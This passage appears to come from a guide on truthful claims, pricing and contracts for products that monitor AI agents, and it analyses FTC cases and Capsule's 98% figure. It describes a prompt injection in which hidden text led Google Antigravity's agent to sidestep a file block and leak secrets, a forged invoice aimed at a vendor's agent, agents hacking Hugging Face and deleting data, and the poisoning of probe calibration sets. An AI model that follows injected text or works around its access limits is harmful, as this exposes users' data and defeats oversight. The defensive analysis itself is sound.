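A settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their Evolv contracts. It excluded schools that had taken part in a trial of at least 30 days before buying, or schools that had bought 15 or more scanners. This is only one settlement, but its terms suggest that a buyer who runs a trial may later find it harder to argue that the advertising was misleading.

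In the third case, the customers were small businesses. Cox Media Group, a US media company, sold them a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and aim advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each.

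The FTC also charged those two firms with supplying the means of deception through marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Security vendors often sell through resellers, and a vendor that gives a reseller a false slide deck could face a similar charge. The FTC issued the final orders on 26 August 2026, and they run for 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

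The Cox case was typical of recent FTC enforcement. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over false or unsupported claims about AI, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker adds that sellers must meet the same standard of evidence even when the buyer is a sophisticated company. A security vendor therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its customers' experts should have known better.

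### A narrower approach at the FTC

The FTC has become more reluctant to act against AI products themselves. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC obtained an order banning it from offering that function. The agency withdrew the order in December 2025. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the FTC no longer thought the complaint described a violation. The agency had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would.

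The withdrawal followed the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review existing orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. DiResta describes the result as a dual approach, with less enforcement over what AI tools can do but continued enforcement over what companies say about them. The Workado and Cox orders both became final after the plan came out.

The withdrawal of the Rytr order therefore does little to protect a vendor that exaggerates. That case concerned lies that other people might tell with Rytr's tool, whereas a security vendor makes its advertising claims itself. The Cox charge against the two suppliers also still stands because, as DLA Piper notes, the FTC named supplying deceptive marketing material to a seller as a proper use of the doctrine when it withdrew the order.

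In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC accepted that an AI system's wrong outputs do not by themselves break the law, but a company may still deceive its customers by misrepresenting how likely errors are. The statement mainly concerns AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims. In it, the FTC also warns that disclosures buried in terms of service will not correct a false impression. By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises "stops rogue agents" on its home page should not bury its miss rate in the documentation.

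None of the three cases concerned software that guards AI agents. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about a model's training and testing. Nobody can yet tell a vendor how many staged runs are enough. Enforcement is also slow, and the sums are modest. DLA Piper notes that if Cox had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case before suing for money in federal court.

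### The rules in the EU and the UK

In the EU, Directive 2006/114/EC protects businesses from misleading advertising. It covers any advertisement that deceives, or is likely to deceive, the people it reaches and so affects what they buy or harms a competitor. Courts and authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser cannot produce that evidence. A vendor may compare its product with a named rival's as long as the comparison is objective and covers relevant, verifiable features. Each member state enforces these rules through its own law, so procedures and penalties differ.

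The UK's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 take the same approach and make misleading advertising to businesses a criminal offence. The UK's advertising code is closer to the US rule because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It also covers advertisements aimed at businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority, which administers the code, can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but cannot fine it. A vendor that keeps the register described above, with dated evidence for each claim, will have most of what it needs in all three places.

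### Working through one claim: Capsule's 98%

Capsule Security, a start-up founded in 2025, sells a monitor that judges each action before an agent carries it out. In September 2026, the company announced that its new detectors had reached 98% accuracy on StepShield, the benchmark of staged coding runs. SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026) attributes the figure to Capsule and reports that the benchmark contains 9,429 runs, but does not report which of them Capsule used.

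Accuracy is the share of all runs that a detector classifies correctly, so it combines misses and false alarms in one number. If most runs are harmless, a detector can score well without detecting any misbehavior. Felicia and colleagues divided their benchmark into a balanced test set of 216 runs, a large test set of 7,935 runs (8.1% of which contain misbehavior) and a training set of 1,278 runs. An accuracy of 98% could mean very different things on the balanced set, the large set and the full collection, as the table shows.

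| Runs used | Accuracy of a detector that never alerts | If all errors are misses | If all errors are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: 108 misbehaving, 108 harmless | 50% | Misses 4 of 108 (4%) | Flags 4 of 108 harmless runs (4%) |
| Large: 639 misbehaving, 7,296 harmless | 92% | Misses 159 of 639 (25%) | Flags 159 of 7,296 harmless runs (2%) |
| All 9,429: 1,386 misbehaving, 8,043 harmless | 85% | Misses 189 of 1,386 (14%) | Flags 189 of 8,043 harmless runs (2%) |

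The same "98%" could therefore describe a detector that catches at least 96% of misbehaving runs or one that misses a quarter of them. Even on the balanced set, it doesn't show how many of the four errors were false alarms. If all four were false alarms among the 108 harmless runs, a customer with 100,000 runs would get about 3,700. If all four were misses, the expected number of false alarms could be close to zero.

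StepShield scores accuracy per run. If Capsule instead counted each step separately, its figure would be much less impressive. The runs average about 13 steps, so a detector with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each step would raise a false alarm in about 23% of harmless runs.

Capsule's 98% is also easier to judge next to an earlier result. The AI reviewer that Felicia and colleagues tested, based on a much older model than Capsule's, correctly judged 205 of the 216 balanced runs, or 95%. On that set, 98% would be about 212. Seven more correct runs would be a real improvement if the difference held up, but chance could explain a difference that small. Capsule also says its system caught violations at the exact step where they occurred. The older reviewer usually did too, so a buyer needs to know how often Capsule's system does.

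The wording changed as the claim spread. Lagonsin (2026), in *Capsule Security launches AI shield to stop rogue acts*, writes that "researchers recorded 98% accuracy", which could lead a reader to think that StepShield's academic creators had tested the product. Anyone can run a published benchmark, and neither article establishes who ran this one. Lagonsin also writes that the detector takes "as little as 71 milliseconds", which is its fastest case, but the article's summary omits "as little as" and describes it as blocking actions "in 71 milliseconds".

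Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, went further in a Techstrong TV interview, *Stopping Rogue AI Agents in Real Time*. He cited the 98% and said Capsule "could have prevented the OpenAI agents from attacking" Hugging Face. He also called StepShield the only academic benchmark for detecting rogue agents, although *StepSafe* alone drew its test runs from five existing ones. Paz did not give the recall, the false-positive rate or the test set in the interview either. Capsule may well have fuller results, but none appear to be public.

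Capsule also said at launch that its best detector scored 96.9% on the company's internal benchmark, against 86% for the strongest outside model. SiliconANGLE notes that Capsule did not identify that model. Without the model's name, version and instructions, nobody can repeat the comparison or judge whether it was fair. A general-purpose model often does much better with instructions adapted to the task, as Uber's researchers found when they gave their reviewer a list of permitted purposes.

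A buyer could use a claim like the one below. Its results are invented, but they would give 98% accuracy on the balanced set.

> In August 2026, our staff ran version 2.1 on StepShield's 216 held-out test runs, which are short coding tasks written by AI models. Version 2.1 flagged 105 of 108 misbehaving runs, 98 of them within three steps of the first unauthorised action. It wrongly flagged 1 of 108 harmless runs. We did not train it on StepShield data. For every 100,000 of your runs, if 10 misbehave, we would expect about 10 correct alerts and 900 false ones, though the number of false alerts could be as high as 5,000. We have not measured these rates for agents that handle email or payments.

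For a slide, the vendor can shorten this to "Flagged 105 of 108 misbehaving coding runs and 1 of 108 harmless ones (StepShield held-out set, our own test, August 2026)", which is more persuasive to an expert than "98% accurate".

The model claim includes a sentence about training because StepShield includes runs meant for developing detectors. A vendor may use them, but a detector trained on one part of the benchmark has an advantage on the rest, since similar models wrote all the runs. Capsule says its training material included real agent records and adversarial examples, some of which could have come from StepShield. The last sentence of the model claim addresses the problem in the Workado case, where customers' texts differed from those the model had learned to classify.

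### Two vendors that publish more

Some vendors already give figures in a usable form. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports that its detector catches about 95 of every 100 prompt injection attempts when false alarms are limited to 1% of legitimate traffic, and nearly 99 when the limit is about 4%. A customer can use these figures to compare the two settings. With 10 attacks hidden among 100,000 legitimate messages, the detector would catch 0.4 more attacks on average at the higher limit and raise about 3,200 more false alarms.

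Constellation also compares its product with competitors' published scores and acknowledges that some of its 16 benchmarks have no comparable figure. This is better than comparing it with an unnamed rival, but weaker than running both products side by side.

NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, publishes its detection and false-positive rates at several settings. At one setting, its detector catches 91.2% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) and wrongly flags 2.1% of harmless prompts. It also discloses that it tested two other models on held-back parts of their own training data instead of on outside benchmarks, which is weaker evidence.

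NeuralTrust's precision figure of 97.8% could still mislead a hurried reader, because it comes from a test in which half of the prompts are jailbreaks. For a customer with one jailbreak in 1,000 prompts, precision would be about 4%.

### Claims to "cover" a list of threats

Vendors often advertise that a product covers a well-known list of threats. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes lists of the ten most serious risks for various kinds of software, and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes the methods of real attackers. Both are useful for planning tests. But "covers" can mean that the product blocks every known form of a threat, that it has one rule related to the threat, or only that the marketing department linked a product feature to the threat in a diagram.

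Suppose a list has 10 entries, each with 20 common methods. A product that recognises one method per entry "covers 10 out of 10" entries but recognises only 10 of the 200 methods, or 5%.

Felicia and colleagues' results show that a rule's source is a poor guide to its quality. Their 847 patterns came from OWASP, MITRE ATT&CK and the rules of Semgrep, a code-scanning tool. A vendor could truthfully advertise those sources, but the patterns wrongly flagged most harmless runs. Their policy monitor had rules for files, networks, programs and data, which sounds comprehensive, but it detected none of the runs in which the agent gained extra permissions or hijacked computing power.

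Lists of attacks also leave out harm that involves no attacker, so a perfect score on ATT&CK would not show that a product can stop an agent that deletes a database while trying to be helpful.

A better claim names the list and its version, then gives for each entry the number of cases the vendor tested and how many the product blocked, only raised an alert for, or missed. Entries the vendor didn't test should stay in the results, with zero cases tested. A buyer who sees that the product blocked 20 of 20 cases for one entry and was never tested on another can tell which entry might need a second product.

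### A written statement of coverage

Buyers also need to know where the product works. Lagonsin reports that Capsule describes its product as one control layer that works across AI platforms, agent frameworks, online applications and endpoints. Paz told Techstrong TV that Capsule stops an agent through hooks, which he said exist "for all agents". A customer cannot tell from these descriptions whether the hook exists for a particular agent on a particular laptop, or who can remove it.

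Before the sale, the vendor should hand over a statement of coverage that names each agent and place. For a company like Maria's it might look like this:

| Agent | What the product sees | Can it block? | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor and Claude Code on company laptops | Tool calls reported through hooks | Yes, before the action | Users with administrator rights can remove the hooks |
| Invoice agent on the company's server | Calls that pass through the gateway | Yes, before the action | Direct calls made with a token |
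| Assistant built into the finance supplier's service | The supplier's daily activity log | No | Alerts can arrive a day late |
| Other agents that staff install themselves | Network connections only | No | The product cannot tell what the agent did |
| An outside attacker's agent | Nothing | No | The company needs other defences |

The statement should also give the version and date of the last test for each row, and list the languages the vendor tested. When the consultancy ML6 tested guardrails on 80,000 Dutch prompts, the best product reached an F1 score of 0.845 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1), according to Sendín (2026) in *Inside AI Guardrails*. Sendín advises companies to test in the languages and fields where they will use the product. A vendor that tested only in English should tell Dutch buyers so.

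The statement belongs in the contract as well as the sales material. If it appears only in the sales material, the customer may find after an incident that the vendor promised less in its documentation.

### "Stops rogue agents" and relabelled tools

When it launched in April 2026, Capsule Security (2026) announced that its product "prevents AI agents from being manipulated, misbehaving, or silently exfiltrating data". Read literally, that means the product never fails. No finite set of test cases can support that claim, and the company's own 98% figure contradicts it.

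Speed claims need similar scrutiny. *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026) reports one such claim by the chip company. A stopping time like this means little until the vendor specifies when the clock starts and what counts as contained. Blocking a single network connection can take a few milliseconds, but noticing that an agent has misread its task usually takes much longer.

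Vendors can fairly say that a product "stops" a specific action under stated conditions, such as "stops payments above $3,200 that pass through the gateway". A fixed rule like this either works or doesn't, and the customer can check it in a minute. If a monitor relies on an AI model's judgement, it is safer to say that it "flags" or "blocks" actions and to give a count. Vendors should also avoid "rogue" in technical documents, because customers use it for everything from a clumsy deletion to a deliberate attack.

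Vendors also exaggerate when they sell an old tool under a new name. They might call a password scanner "agent identity security", or a filter for chat messages an "agent firewall". In an extreme case, the FTC alleged that Cox's "Active Listening", which was sold as an AI service, was a resold mailing list.

Old tools can help against misbehaving agents, and narrower tokens and delayed deletion would have helped at PocketOS. But when a vendor relabels an old tool as agent protection, the customer may pay again for something it already owns, or assume that the tool analyses what agents do. The vendor can avoid both problems by describing the function plainly: "Our scanner finds passwords and keys in files. Agents can misuse these, so we now list which agents can read each file."

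A buyer can ask which functions the vendor has added for agents, when it added them, and whether the buyer's current licence already includes the rest. The buyer can then test the product on two agent runs with the same commands, including a deletion that the task calls for in only one run. A product that treats both runs identically may still be worth buying, but it does not judge whether an action fits the task.

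### Selling by fear

Vendors are using the break-in at Hugging Face to sell their products. CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* reports Nvidia saying that its platform could have stopped the hack, and Paz made the same claim for Capsule. Either may be right, since another barrier around OpenAI's test environment might well have contained the agents, but each vendor needs evidence that its own product could have done so.

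As evidence, Paz says Capsule can feed the data OpenAI released into its system and "detect that pretty easily". But it is much easier to detect an attack after reading about it than to detect the next one. The agents' tasks were also hacking exercises, so a monitor that flags every attack would have caught the break-in but stopped all the legitimate work too. To support the claim, a vendor would have to show that its product can distinguish attacks on permitted targets from attacks on outsiders, using settings the vendor fixed before seeing the data.

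The product would also have needed hooks in OpenAI's agents, and Hugging Face could not have put them there. A sales team that tells ordinary businesses "this could have saved Hugging Face" is therefore misleading them.

To describe a threat honestly, a vendor should choose an incident that resembles the customer's situation and include the inconvenient facts. For a company that uses coding agents, PocketOS is a better example than a break-in during a hacking test, as long as the vendor mentions that the data was recovered. The vendor should also explain which of its product's functions would have helped, and whether a cheaper measure would have worked as well. A customer with an account-wide token on a laptop has good reason to worry, and the vendor can help more by pointing out that token than by telling a story about someone else's.

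Many critics of exaggerated claims also have something to sell. CrowdStrike and Adversa AI sell security products, and the law firms that warn about misleading AI claims earn fees for reviewing such claims. These interests don't make the criticism wrong, but readers should prefer criticism that anyone can check. For example, they can check the arithmetic on Capsule's 98% using only the published sizes of the test sets.

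### Whether careful vendors lose sales

A vendor that publishes "flagged 105 of 108, wrongly flagged 1 of 108" may appear in the same comparison table as one that advertises "99.9% protection". Some buyers will choose the vendor claiming 99.9%. They may have a week to decide, no one on staff who can run a test, and a manager who wants the strongest product. Publishing a product's limits also gives competitors material for their sales calls.

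Renewals reduce the careful vendor's disadvantage. Suppose it wins 20 customers and keeps 90% of them each year, while a bolder vendor wins 25 and keeps 70%. After three years, the bolder vendor still leads slightly in total customer-years, by 54.8 to 54.2. After four, the careful vendor leads by 68.8 to 63.3. A start-up whose investors want growth within 18 months may not be able to wait that long.

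The calculation also depends on customers noticing when a product disappoints them. Misses are much harder to notice than false alarms, so a vendor that lies about its recall is much less likely to lose renewals than one that lies about its false-positive rate. Outside tests and legal enforcement are therefore most needed for claims about detection, but the law has been a weak deterrent so far. A large company can afford Cox's $880,000, and the FTC mentions no payment in its summaries of the Workado order.

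A careful vendor can still protect itself by leading with its best true figure, as Constellation does, and keeping the full table one click away. It can also offer every prospect a trial that produces the same counts as its published page. In the US, it can challenge a rival's advertising before the National Advertising Division, the industry review body whose findings Fleischaker describes. The division's decisions are not legally binding, but they are public, and regulators refer to them.

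Buyers can do the most to discourage exaggerated claims. If a company's bid form asks for the number of misbehaving runs detected, the number of harmless runs flagged, the test set and the date, a vendor with only an accuracy figure has to find the rest or leave those boxes empty. Large customers can make completing the form a condition of bidding, and smaller ones can copy it. Until that becomes normal, a careful vendor should expect to lose some early sales, mostly among buyers who do not test products themselves. But exaggerating to win those sales would leave the buyers relying on protection they do not have.

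## Pricing, default settings, contracts and support after the sale

A vendor can describe its product accurately and still leave a customer unprotected, because the feature the customer needs may cost extra or be switched off by default. If the product fails, the contract limits what the customer can recover. A product that worked when it was sold can also get worse when somebody changes an AI model.

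### The dispute over paid security logs

In 2023, Chinese hackers used a flaw in how Microsoft checked access tokens to read email at 25 organisations and government agencies. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reports that the intrusion went on for a month before a US federal agency noticed unusual activity in its audit logs. Several other organisations could not detect it, according to The Record's *CISA works with Microsoft to expand cloud logging*.

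The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been arguing with Microsoft about such logs for some time. After an earlier breach, it had ordered government agencies to track the intruders in their networks, then realised that some might not be able to because their licence level was too low. Nextgov's *CISA Director* (2022) reports that in November 2022, months before the email breach, CISA's head, Jen Easterly, objected to extra charges for event logs. CISA later confirmed that customers on Microsoft's basic enterprise licence had had to pay extra for several logs critical for detecting attacks.

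Microsoft relented in July 2023, announcing in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. It reserved longer retention, tools for judging the extent of a break-in, and automated transfer of logs to other software for the premium tier.

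In *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, Goldstein, a senior CISA official, called paid access to necessary logs "a recipe for inadequate visibility". He added that the agency's logs had helped Microsoft and CISA find other victims. One customer's logs can therefore protect customers who have none, so a buyer who considers only its own benefit will buy too few.

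### What agent controls cost now

Microsoft now sells controls for AI agents under the name Agent 365, at a list price of $15 per user per month. Some functions come free with any Microsoft cloud subscription. Microsoft divides them like this:

| Included with a cloud subscription | Needs an Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|
| Agent identities and a registry of agents | Automatic management of agents from creation to retirement |
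| Manual blocking and deletion of agents | Threat detection and blocking |
| Discovery of AI on laptops, and blocking of unapproved agents there | Access rules that respond to risk |
| Audit logs | Data loss prevention and threat investigation |

Free-tier customers can find an agent and stop it by hand, which is a better starting point than email customers had before 2023. Audit logs appear in both of Microsoft's lists, so a buyer should ask which events each tier records and how long it keeps them.

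Besides paying the $15, a large company must already hold the Microsoft 365 E5 licence, or the cheaper E3 licence plus two security suites, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026).

Charging per user can also distort how a company assigns responsibility. An employee who lends their own access to an agent needs a licence. If an agent has its own access, only its owner, sponsor or manager needs a licence, and one person may sponsor any number of agents. A company with 300 such agents would pay $4,500 a month if each had a different owner, but $15 if one employee owned them all. That employee could not know what 300 agents are supposed to do. Microsoft recommends licensing everyone who uses or manages agents, but admits that customers have limited ways to see who they are. An agent tied to an unlicensed user is not entitled to the paid protections, so a clerical oversight can leave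 it unmonitored.

Other pricing units also have side effects. Charging per agent gives staff a reason not to register their agents. Charging per gigabyte encourages customers to record less, and charging per checked action encourages them to exempt actions from checks. A flat price for a broad band, such as "up to 500 agents", avoids most of this, although companies just over the limit will object to paying more.

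### Which functions should cost extra

Vendors have a sound argument for paid tiers because some functions are expensive to run. StepShield's AI reviewer cost $0.30 per 1,000 steps. At that rate, checking a million tool calls a day would cost about $9,000 a month, or $18 per agent for a company with 500 agents. If the vendor included this checking for free, it would have to raise the basic price, even for a firm with three agents that doesn't need it. Microsoft adds that customers differ in where and how long they want to keep logs, and that a free basic tier lets them start managing agents at once.

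Storage cost is a weak reason to charge extra for the records themselves. The same company would need 720 GB to store 180 days of tool-call records. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs $72 a month, or 14 cents per agent. Even with backups and search indexes, storage would cost far less than the AI reviewer.

The timing of the need matters as well. A customer that has kept its records can pay for analysis after an incident, but nobody can sell it records that no system made. It also can't wait for a purchase order to stop an agent that is deleting files. A fair basic product therefore includes:

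- a full record of tool calls and refusals, kept for at least six months, with free export
- the list of agents and a separate identity for each
- a manual stop, including revocation of credentials
- fixed rules that block irreversible actions
- repairs to the product's own security flaws, and warnings when it stops working

Vendors can reasonably charge for AI review of every step an agent takes, longer retention, connections to other security tools, and staff who answer alerts at night. But a basic tier without any detection should not have the same name as the tier used in the advertised tests.

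### How a default list can undo a protection

Google Antigravity is a code editor with a built-in agent. In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration in which the agent read an integration guide with instructions hidden in one-point type, followed them, and sent credentials and private source code to the attacker. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), whose author sold security tools for almost ten years, describes three protections that should have prevented this.

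The default settings denied the agent access to the secret files, so it printed their contents with a terminal command instead. The approval setting was "agent decides", which left the agent to judge whether to ask a person. The default list of permitted internet addresses included the domain where the attacker collected the data.

A vendor's default list of permitted addresses has to suit thousands of customers, so it will tend to include popular services for sharing files or testing software, where anyone can open an account. A rule that permits the whole domain permits an attacker's account as well as the customer's. The safest default is an empty list that the customer fills during setup. If that is impractical, the product should show which entries the customer's agents have used. A customer whose agents used 12 of 200 permitted addresses in the past month can remove the other 188 with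 little risk.

### Why monitors arrive in alert-only mode

Vendors have good reasons to start with a monitor that only sends alerts. They do not yet know what the customer has authorised, and with a 5.6% false-positive rate, a blocking monitor would wrongly stop about three of Maria's 60 daily invoices. Her employer might remove it within a week.

Vendors also have a self-interested reason to prefer alerts to blocking. Customers notice wrongly blocked actions more readily than harmful ones that get through, so a vendor that cares mainly about renewals will lean towards alerts, even for actions no customer would want to allow.

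The remedy is to set the default separately for each kind of action and to give the alert-only period an end date. For the invoice agent, the defaults might be:

| Action | At installation | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Change bank details, delete live data or switch off the monitor | Block | Block |
| Release a payment | Hold for a person | Hold for a person |
| Send data to an outside address | Block unless the customer has listed it | Also remove unused addresses |
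| Take a step that an AI reviewer finds out of place | Alert only | Hold or block, if the measured error rate is acceptable |
| Read permitted files | Allow and record | Allow and record |

In 30 days, Maria's agent makes 1,800 runs. Suppose the AI reviewer would have blocked nine of them, and people find all nine harmless. The measured false-positive rate is 0.5%, and the true rate is probably below 1%. The agent's owner can expect one wrongly stopped invoice about every three days, and can decide whether the protection is worth that. If nobody sets a date for this decision, the reviewer tends to stay in alert-only mode permanently.

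The product's main screen should list every agent still in alert-only mode. Updates should not change the customer's settings, because restoring the vendor's default list can reopen a route the customer had closed.

### What a liability cap leaves uncovered

Contracts often limit what a vendor pays for a product failure to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose a vendor charges Maria's company $54,000 a year, and its monitor misses an attack that sends $300,000 to a false supplier. With this cap, the company can recover at most 18% of its loss. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as missed sales, which can be most of the damage when the product wrongly stops an agent.

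Vendors need some cap on liability because one flaw can harm many customers at once. If a flaw caused the same loss at 1,000 customers in the same week, a vendor with annual revenue of $54 million would owe them $300 million. An unlimited promise would be worth little because the vendor would go bankrupt before paying. A cap of five times the annual fee is more realistic for failures within the vendor's control. In the example, it would pay each customer $270,000, or 90% of the loss.

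Some security vendors advertise a breach warranty, a promise to pay up to a stated sum if an attack succeeds despite the product. Its value depends on the exclusions, which may rule out a claim if the customer ran an old version, left some machines uncovered, ignored an alert or kept the product in alert-only mode. If a customer with a $1 million warranty has a 2% chance each year of a $300,000 loss, and the exclusions rule out half of the cases, the average payout is about $3,000 a year.

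A warranty may define a breach as access by an unauthorised outsider. The PocketOS agent was the customer's own and used a valid token, so a warranty with that definition would have paid nothing. Buyers should ask for wording that covers an agent acting outside its owner's instructions, whether or not an attacker caused it.

### Who answers for a miss or a wrongful stop

No monitor is perfect, so a single miss does not show that the vendor broke its promise. A fair contract would separate errors the customer knowingly accepted from failures that only the vendor could have prevented.

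| What happened | Who should normally bear the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed one run, and its overall miss rate matches the published figure | Customer, apart from any warranty | The customer bought a product with a known error rate |
| The monitor missed a run because a fault had switched it off without warning | Vendor | The customer could not have known |
| The agent ran somewhere the product does not cover | Customer if the vendor disclosed the gap, otherwise vendor | The customer can guard only against gaps it knows about |
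| A false alarm stopped legitimate work, at about the published rate | Customer | It could have chosen a milder response |
| A faulty update stopped every agent | Vendor | Only the vendor could have tested it first |
| The vendor's staff or agents damaged the customer's data | Vendor | The customer did not direct them |

A customer can support the first and fourth rows by putting the vendor's test results in the contract, with the version and settings. It should also ask for:

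- a repeat of the test each year, and a refund for the unused months if the results fall below an agreed level
- a higher cap for faulty updates and for harm done through the vendor's own access
- permission to test the product and publish the results
- notice of relevant misses within a fixed number of days
- six months to export its records after the contract ends, including when the vendor closes or is sold

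A firm with 20 employees will rarely get a vendor to change its contract. It can still compare two vendors' standard terms and choose a one-year contract over a three-year one so that it can leave sooner.

### When the security product causes the damage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, its endpoint security product. Gizmodo reports that the update had passed the company's validation checks "despite containing problematic content data". The update crashed millions of Windows devices. The outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, although no attacker was involved. Security software of this type has deep access to a computer in order to watch other programs, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine.

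Delta Air Lines, which says it cancelled about 7,000 flights and lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing, sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replies that Delta turned down help and had outdated systems that prolonged its recovery. It also argues that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's computers, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation.

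In May 2025, a Georgia state judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, by CrowdStrike (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). She also allowed a claim of computer trespass but dismissed some of the fraud allegations (AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

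News reports disagree about how much of the case survived. ch-aviation writes that all of Delta's claims went ahead except two it had withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes a much narrower case and says the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. Either way, the judge decided only that some claims could succeed if Delta's allegations were true, not that CrowdStrike had been negligent.

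Others hurt by the outage have had mixed results in court. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a shareholders' claim in January 2026 because it did not adequately allege a motive to mislead or severe recklessness. That month, another federal judge let Delta passengers pursue some claims the court had earlier dismissed, according to Caulder's *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026).

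For a buyer, a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain substitute for good contract terms. The Georgia ruling came ten months after the outage and settled only which arguments Delta could make. The contract should state which updates the vendor may install without asking, and how the customer can delay the rest.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. If a vendor whose product runs on a million machines sends an update to 1% of them and waits an hour, a fault that crashes every updated machine will crash 10,000 instead of a million. Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first group. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 machines in the first stage, and those machines should resemble the rest.

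Delaying an urgent detection rule leaves customers unprotected. A vendor can send the rule to everyone in alert-only mode, then turn on blocking in stages, because a bad rule could revoke every agent's credentials at once and halt a customer's payments.

### The vendor's own agents

Security vendors increasingly use AI agents themselves to sort alerts, investigate incidents and contain other agents. A vendor's agent may be able to read a customer's logs and suspend the customer's accounts, so it needs the same controls as Maria's invoice agent. The controls are more urgent for the vendor's agent because it works for many companies at once.

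Suppose a vendor's agent handles 20 alerts a day for each of 200 customers, or 4,000 decisions a day. If it wrongly suspends an account once in 10,000 decisions, this will happen to some customer every two or three days. The agent is also exposed to prompt injection. A forged invoice could contain one instruction for Maria's agent and another telling the vendor's agent to close the alert as harmless.

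The vendor should give its agent a separate credential for each customer, so that instructions hidden in one customer's logs cannot affect another's accounts. Customers should receive a record of everything the agent did in their systems, in the same format as the records of their own agents. They should also be able to turn the agent off without losing the rest of the product.

Before the sale, the vendor should tell customers which agents it uses on their data, what each agent can change, and which outside AI companies receive the data. A vendor that insists on monitoring for other companies' agents should be able to say what monitors its own agents. In the contract, the vendor should accept the same responsibility for its agents as for its employees, since the customer did not choose the model or its instructions.

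### Retesting after a change of model

A detector can fail when the AI model it monitors is updated, even if the detector itself hasn't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. A probe scores each prompt and flags it if the score reaches a threshold.

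They trained each probe on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later version and retested the same probe and threshold on the same prompts. They did this for 16 updates of publicly available models and repeated the test for two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in all.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A customer with 1,000 harmless prompts a day would go from 10 false alarms a day to 151. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79% of harmful prompts, because the probe was flagging more prompts of both kinds.

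One update had the opposite effect, cutting the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier level but also cutting detection from 73.8% to 36.5%. A customer might have welcomed the drop in false alarms without noticing that the probe now missed most harmful prompts.

A common check would have missed all of this. It measures how well a detector ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. That ranking hardly changed in any of the 18 cases, because an update can raise all the scores together and push many harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the order of the prompts. The vendor has to measure the error rates at the threshold the customer uses.

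The repair takes little compute. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In all nine cases where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. But the repair may not restore the detection rate, which in the worst case ended at 35%, below the original 40%. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When they slipped 10 carefully chosen harmful prompts among the 1,000, the reset probes flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

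These figures do not apply directly to products that watch agents. The models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and the probes judged prompts instead of actions. Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into one that follows instructions, a bigger change than most customers make. A monitor at a gateway reads tool calls and has its own model, so a new model in the customer's agent does not change how it scores a given call. But the new agent may make different calls, and the monitor's error rates on those are unknown until someone measures them.

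A retest should match what changed:

- If the vendor changes the monitor's model, it can replay recorded runs. At StepShield's price, 3,000 runs of 13 steps each would cost about $12.
- If the customer changes the agent's model, old recordings show only how the previous agent behaved. The tester needs fresh runs of the same tasks.
- If the detector reads the agent's internal activity, every change to the agent's model calls for a new threshold.

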